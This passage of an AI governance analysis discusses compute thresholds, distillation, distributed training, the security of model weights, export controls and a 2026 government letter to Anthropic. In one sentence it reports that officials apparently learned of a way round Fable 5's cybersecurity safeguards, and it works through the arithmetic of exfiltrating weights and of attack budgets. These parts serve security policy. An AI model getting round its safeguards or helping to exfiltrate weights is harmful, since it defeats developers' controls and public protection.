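Raising the threshold would solve only the first problem. Ansari cites researchers who want the EU to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold without a new vote of the full European Parliament, but as of July 2026 it was still 10²⁵ in the text of the European Commission's *Article 51*.

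### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software or human raters score the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards what scored well. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this stage and other fine-tuning out of the computation total. Together these usually took about 1 per cent as much computation as the main training run, and about 14 per cent in the largest comparable case they knew of. Remeasuring that computation for every new version would also have been inconvenient.

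That advice is now out of date. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into training after the main run, on what was probably a smaller model. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the main run and the same again on reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold only if both stages count. All three laws now count both stages.

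GPT-5 apparently used less training computation than an older model, though it is generally more capable. A threshold set between the two would have covered the older model and missed GPT-5. This shows the risk of relying on one number, but Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, so it doesn't prove that training compute has stopped mattering.

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, which doesn't add to the training total. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, cites an estimate that some of these techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

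*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more computation per answer. Heim and Koessler note that larger models also benefit from the techniques that improve smaller ones, so the models' ranking may change less than their absolute abilities.

A threshold that included computation at the time of use would depend on each customer's settings as well as on the model, so the same weights could be above or below it from one use to the next. It would probably be more practical to test the model with large amounts of computation before release and to have cloud providers watch for unusually heavy use.

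### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a more capable model and trains a smaller one to imitate them, which can save most of the cost of training. Under the EU guidelines, the developer does not have to count the computation that trained the larger model, but must count the computation that generated the answers unless those answers are public.

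This makes a large difference to the total. Suppose the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has a trillion parameters. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so 100 billion tokens of answers would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer would add only 2 per cent of the EU threshold to its own total, while gaining some of the benefit of a training run ten times the threshold.

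Counting the larger model's training in full would be simple but too harsh, since a student model trained on a few thousand of its answers would be counted as using the full 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's original law was more sensible. JD Supra reports that it explicitly covered distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at $1.80 per chip-hour. California's law doesn't mention distilled models.

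If the answers came from a rival's commercial service, the rival is better placed than the regulator to notice a customer asking millions of systematic questions, and it has a strong commercial reason to refuse to answer them. But it can't do much to stop someone from collecting answers from a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Training spread over distant sites

Chips in a large training run normally share results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Developers can instead put a copy of the model at each site, train the copies separately for a while, and then combine the changes. This needs far less communication but wastes some computation.

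An early public example was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect and volunteers trained on three continents in 2024. Training it on about a trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Its chips spent about 83 per cent of their time on useful work when the run spanned continents. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP lost the same share, it would need about 39,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 32,000, or ten sites with 3,900 each. The loss might not stay that small, since a larger model has far more data to exchange between sites.

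Splitting a training run across ten sites doesn't change the developer's legal duty, because all three laws count the total for the model, not for each building. But it makes the run harder for anyone else to notice. Ansari reports that software becomes worse at recognising training when the work is spread across providers, and none of the ten sites would stand out from its chip-hours alone. Hooker doubts that anyone could trace a run whose hardware belongs to many participants. For now, this is mainly a problem for rules aimed at developers who want to hide, because a company that plans to sell its model would have trouble explaining where it came from if it hid the training run.

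### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers know how much compute a training run will use before they start, can calculate it with little effort, and can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Compute also tracks spending, so a threshold excludes most universities and small companies. A regulator would then test the models above the threshold for dangerous abilities and base any further requirements on the results. EU law already uses a simple count this way for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks.

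They accept that the number is a crude measure of danger. More computation tends to make a model better at predicting its data, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, and nothing else connected them, the correlation between computation and risk would be only about 0.5. That would be good enough for deciding whom to question first, but a poor basis for a ban.

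Hooker thinks even the modest use is shortsighted. She notes that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. On one public leaderboard, the best small models' average score rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Small models also beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

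This last comparison overstates her case, because the laws count operations rather than parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the EU formula, Falcon, the weaker model, used about five times as much computation, which is still a substantial gap but well short of the 22-fold difference in parameters.

Events since 2024 have supported each side on some points. Hooker complained that the rules left out basic details, such as how to treat merged models, and that developers could exploit the gaps. The Commission's guidelines have since filled many of those gaps. She also warned that thresholds might have no practical effect, since no known model had then reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast of 81 models by 2028 suggests the opposite problem, that too many models will reach the threshold. But GPT-5 and the growth of reinforcement learning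 support her view that the link between the size of the main training run and a model's abilities can change quickly, whereas Heim and Koessler had expected any such change to be gradual.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that moves each year to a set percentile of the models released, combined with other measures of risk. This would keep the workload steady. But the threshold would select the same share of models however dangerous they were, and a developer planning a training run couldn't know where it would be when the model came out.

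Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using capability tests to adjust the threshold instead. If a new model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP matched the score of an older model trained with 10²⁶, the regulator would lower the threshold by the same proportion. This accounts directly for better training methods, though the tests would have to be hard to cheat and the regulator would need a margin for error. Each reduction would also put more developers over the threshold. Officials could offset some of the extra work by quickly releasing models from oversight if they turn out to be harmless.

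The arguments for using a threshold as a first filter are stronger than those against it, provided the regulator can also designate models that fall below the threshold. The EU can do this, taking into account a model's abilities and number of users. Fairly frequent errors are acceptable if the filter only requires a developer to file a short report, but not if it triggers a licensing rule that could stop a $125 million training run.

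### OpenAI's run on hold

OpenAI said in August 2026 that its largest planned training run, a reinforcement-learning run, was on hold for safety reasons, and it restarted the run on 28 August. So a developer can stop a very large run when it wants to. Engineers save copies of the weights as training proceeds, so they can usually pause a run and continue later without losing much work, and they can use the chips for other work in the meantime.

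Because chips can be switched from training to other work, a developer loses little by pausing a training run, and outsiders would struggle to confirm the pause. If OpenAI moved the chips to answering customers' questions, the data centre would use about as much electricity as before and look the same from above. A cloud provider could confirm that a particular job had stopped on its own machines, but it couldn't rule out that the developer had moved the job to another company's. If the run hadn't started yet, the provider would have no job to check.

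The EU's rules might not have helped. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the paused run was improving a model that OpenAI had already reported, OpenAI would have had to keep assessing the risks, but it would not have had to give notice of the same threshold again. Neither California's law nor New York's gives officials a say in when a run resumes.

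H100s already count their own operations, which could in principle help an inspector check a claim like OpenAI's. But the counters are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. A more realistic first step would be to require developers to name the sites for any run above the threshold before it starts, and to keep the job records for an outside auditor. The auditor could then compare those records with the cloud provider's chip-hours.

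## Protecting model weights

A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, but the weights it produces can fit on a memory card. Before release, only the developer and perhaps one or two cloud companies hold them. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, which makes weights a weaker chokepoint than the small number of holders suggests. The United States created a licence requirement for exporting weights in 2025 and never enforced it. Protection therefore depends mainly on developers' own computer security, and outsiders have little evidence of how good it is.

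### How weights do on the six questions

Weights fit the chokepoint template best on the number of holders, since only a few well-known developers have leading closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights. These developers can also tell lawful recipients from unlawful ones more easily than sellers of chips or cold tablets can. They sell answers rather than weights, so hardly anyone outside the company has a good reason to receive the file. A chip seller has to pick out a few bad orders among thousands of good ones, whereas a developer can treat almost any outward transfer of weights as suspect.

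An inventory check that would detect the theft of nuclear material would not detect the copying of model weights. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant that holds 500 kg, the next inventory should show 492 kg. If someone copies a developer's weights, the developer still has every copy it had before, so the material unaccounted for is zero. Weights also give off no radiation and need no special container. An inspector can confirm that the known copies are where they should be, but can't confirm that no others exist.

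Refusing to share model weights limits access only while the weights remain secret. A thief can supply perfect copies to anyone, so the number of suppliers can go from one to hundreds in a day. Each additional site that stores the weights adds to the risk of theft. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 10 per cent with five sites and 33 per cent with 20.

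Whether a wrongdoer needs a particular set of weights depends on what else is available. Someone who wants the strongest model in the world has to steal it or pay for access, but someone who can make do with a model from several months ago can often download one.

### A terabyte in 13 minutes

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte. The file is then 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. A network connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer it in

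8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Nobody could expect an inspector to notice in that time, let alone a licensing office.

The file is still far bigger than anything the model normally sends out, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave. A service that produces a million tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each, sends its customers 32 megabits a second. A connection limited to that speed would take nearly three days to carry the weights, even if it carried nothing else. A thief who could use only a tenth of it without anyone noticing would need 29 days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. These limits don't stop someone from carrying the file out of the building on a drive, so the developer also needs to control who can get near the machines.

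### Classification 4E091

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, also created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the control by the damage a single leak could do. A terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and officials would struggle to stop further copies from spreading. The bureau therefore planned to refuse most licence applications.

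The rule would mainly have affected developers that wanted to keep copies of their models abroad, for example to give foreign customers faster service. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favoured allies could receive weights without an individual licence, even at their sites in most other countries, if they met certain security conditions. Companies from elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. The rule also applied to foreign developers that had trained their models on controlled American chips, so a French company with a large enough model could have needed American permission to send its own weights to a Brazilian customer.

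Customers who used a model over the internet needed no licence, because the weights stayed where they were. That made the control much less burdensome than it might sound.

BIS exempted published weights because it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Independent researchers use open models to study safety, and small companies use them to build products such as translation tools. The exemption also covered closed models weaker than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download.

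This meant the lower limit of the control would rise over time. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. A developer could also train a published model further with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as GPT-4's entire training run, and keep the result secret without coming under the rule. BIS was sensible to abandon controls that open models had made pointless, but its approach meant the control on any given model would expire as soon as an open one caught up.

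A more basic weakness is that a licence requirement doesn't stop theft. The most useful part of 4E091 was probably its security conditions, which would have made weights harder to steal from some foreign data centres. But those conditions applied only to exported weights. The rule did not require developers to secure weights they kept in the United States.

Nobody found out how well these controls would work. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 but left its text in place, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* explains. According to Holland & Knight, the remote-access rule of November 2026 removed the classification and the provision on weights trained abroad. In that rule, BIS acknowledges that the earlier one "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

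### The letter to Anthropic

While 4E091 was still in the regulations, the Commerce Department tried a much blunter control. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way round the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from doing cybersecurity work.

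The existing classification could not have imposed the letter's restrictions, because it did not cover remote use and it exempted foreign staff at American companies, whom the letter covered. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

A second letter two weeks later let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Fable came back on 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted its controls on both models, but the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, published later in July, says that only approved American institutions could use Mythos.

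The episode is a good example of how cheap enforcement can be when one company holds the only copies. It took one letter and a few hours. It also shows how much harm a badly aimed control can do to lawful users. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, and nobody claimed that the weights had gone anywhere. Customers who fear another shutdown can switch to a model that they run themselves. Chinese models already accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, in mid-2026. (OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of everyone who uses AI, so the Chinese share of the whole market may be much lower.)

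As with rented computing power, the legal basis was shaky. BIS had advised since 2009 that using software remotely isn't an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Five levels of security

A licence can regulate where a developer sends its model weights, but preventing theft requires security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out the five levels (SL1 to SL5) usually used to rate that security. Each level is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the one below.

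| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report that identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. Irregular is a security company, and its chief executive is one of the report's authors. Some of the attacks go through the network, and others through employees, suppliers or the building. A developer that spends its whole budget defending against one kind may gain very little, because an attacker can choose another.

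The budgets help show why SL2 isn't enough for a leading model. Suppose stealing the weights saves the thief a $125 million training run. An attack that costs $1 million is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above 0.8 per cent, and one that costs $10 million if the chance is above 8 per cent. A government that wants the model for military use might accept much worse odds. Even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard for the top level, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

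Developers have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, unlike a pharmacy that profits from selling too many cold tablets. But a company will normally spend only enough to protect itself. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion (invented figures), the developer has reason to stop spending long before the public would want it to. Strict security also slows down researchers who work with the weights every day, which immediately hurts a company racing its rivals.

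### What developers claim, and who checks

Anthropic made one of the more detailed public claims about weight security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had adopted more than 100 security controls, including the limits on outgoing data, and that these should protect the weights from most attackers, such as organised criminals and terrorist groups. It did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The protection it described roughly corresponds to SL3, though Anthropic uses its own scale.

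Outsiders can't easily say much more about the rest of the industry. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker offers only a personal estimate of developers' security levels because developers don't state them publicly. A company's description of its controls also isn't evidence that they work. The IAEA checks governments' declarations of how much plutonium they have, but AI developers usually report on and inspect their own protection of weights.

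Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers. But a developer could publish the security level it claims, the name of the outside firm that tested it and the date of the test without revealing much that attackers could use. The EU could require this under its existing cybersecurity duty for the largest models. To limit spending, a regulator could start with the few companies whose models are clearly more capable than any downloadable model.

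Protecting the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to produce them. Developers can keep weights in a few secure places, but training methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. RAND has extended its five security levels to these methods and concluded that they are far harder to contain than weights. An engineer who changes jobs can lawfully take a good deal of know-how, which may be more useful than the weights to a rival with plenty of chips.

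### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without taking the weights. Protecting the weights better does not prevent this, because the company sells the answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts in an apparent attempt to copy how it reasons.

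Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month. An ordinary programmer might easily exceed that, so a cap on each account would inconvenience honest customers before it stopped the copying. A provider has to work out which accounts belong together, much as pharmacies have to use their logs to catch a person who buys cold tablets at ten different shops.

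These disclosures warrant caution because only the companies can see their own logs, and linking an account to a particular developer takes judgement. Anthropic competes with all three of the developers it named, and it cited the copying as an argument for tighter chip controls, which it already favoured. Developers also routinely test rivals' models, so some of the exchanges may have been meant to compare models rather than to collect training material.

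The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much ability anyone gained. At 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of the text in a 15-trillion-token training run. MiniMax's 13 million would come to 13 billion. Well-chosen answers can matter far out of proportion to their volume, particularly in the later stages of training, but 150,000 of them can't account for most of a leading model's knowledge. A convincing estimate would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies could do that with the real data.

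A developer could prevent most distillation by serving only vetted customers. This may be worth doing for a model with dangerous cybersecurity skills, at least for a few months, but with a general chatbot it would mean turning away most users.

### How long secrecy withholds a capability

Keeping a model's weights secret stops being useful once someone publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were about four months behind the best closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found longer gaps. In May it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, and in July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable to an American model from about six months earlier.

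These figures give a rough value for preventing a theft:

months of secrecy lost = lag of open models − months since release

If downloadable models lag four to eight months behind, someone who steals a model on the day of its release gets its abilities that much sooner than by waiting to download a similar one. Stealing it three months later would give them a lead of one to five months. If the developer was already using the model internally three months before release, stealing it then would give them seven to eleven months. Security therefore matters most before the public knows the model exists, when outsiders are also least able to ask about its security.

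The value of a few months depends on what people do with them. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, four months may be enough to repair the most important systems, provided the developer gives the owners of those systems early access to the model. Preparing for a new biological threat takes much longer. BIS made a similar argument for 4E091, that holding back each generation of models would give people time to understand the risks and prepare for them.

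The lag between open and closed models measures general ability, so it could be misleading for a specific danger. An open model might match a closed one on most tests and still be a year behind at designing proteins, or it might be ahead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard in July 2026, and Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights within days, but one leaderboard doesn't show that K3 was as capable in general. The lag also depends on decisions that could change. If distillation is helping open developers keep up, stopping it would lengthen the lag. Chinese companies might also decide their best models are too valuable to give away, and then a stolen closed model would stay ahead of the free ones for much longer.

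Once weights are public, the remaining control is on the chips needed to run them, and a large open model doesn't need many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs at least 13 of them, which in practice means two standard eight-chip servers. At about $40,000 a chip, those servers' chips would cost $640,000. At half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on one server. By the National Law Review's count, a data centre outside the United States could provide Chinese companies with 94 such servers before reaching the limit in the remote-access rule, enough to run 47 copies of the model at one byte per parameter. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a determined group from running one copy, but they can limit how many copies a company runs, which matters if it wants to serve millions of customers or run thousands of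 automated hackers.
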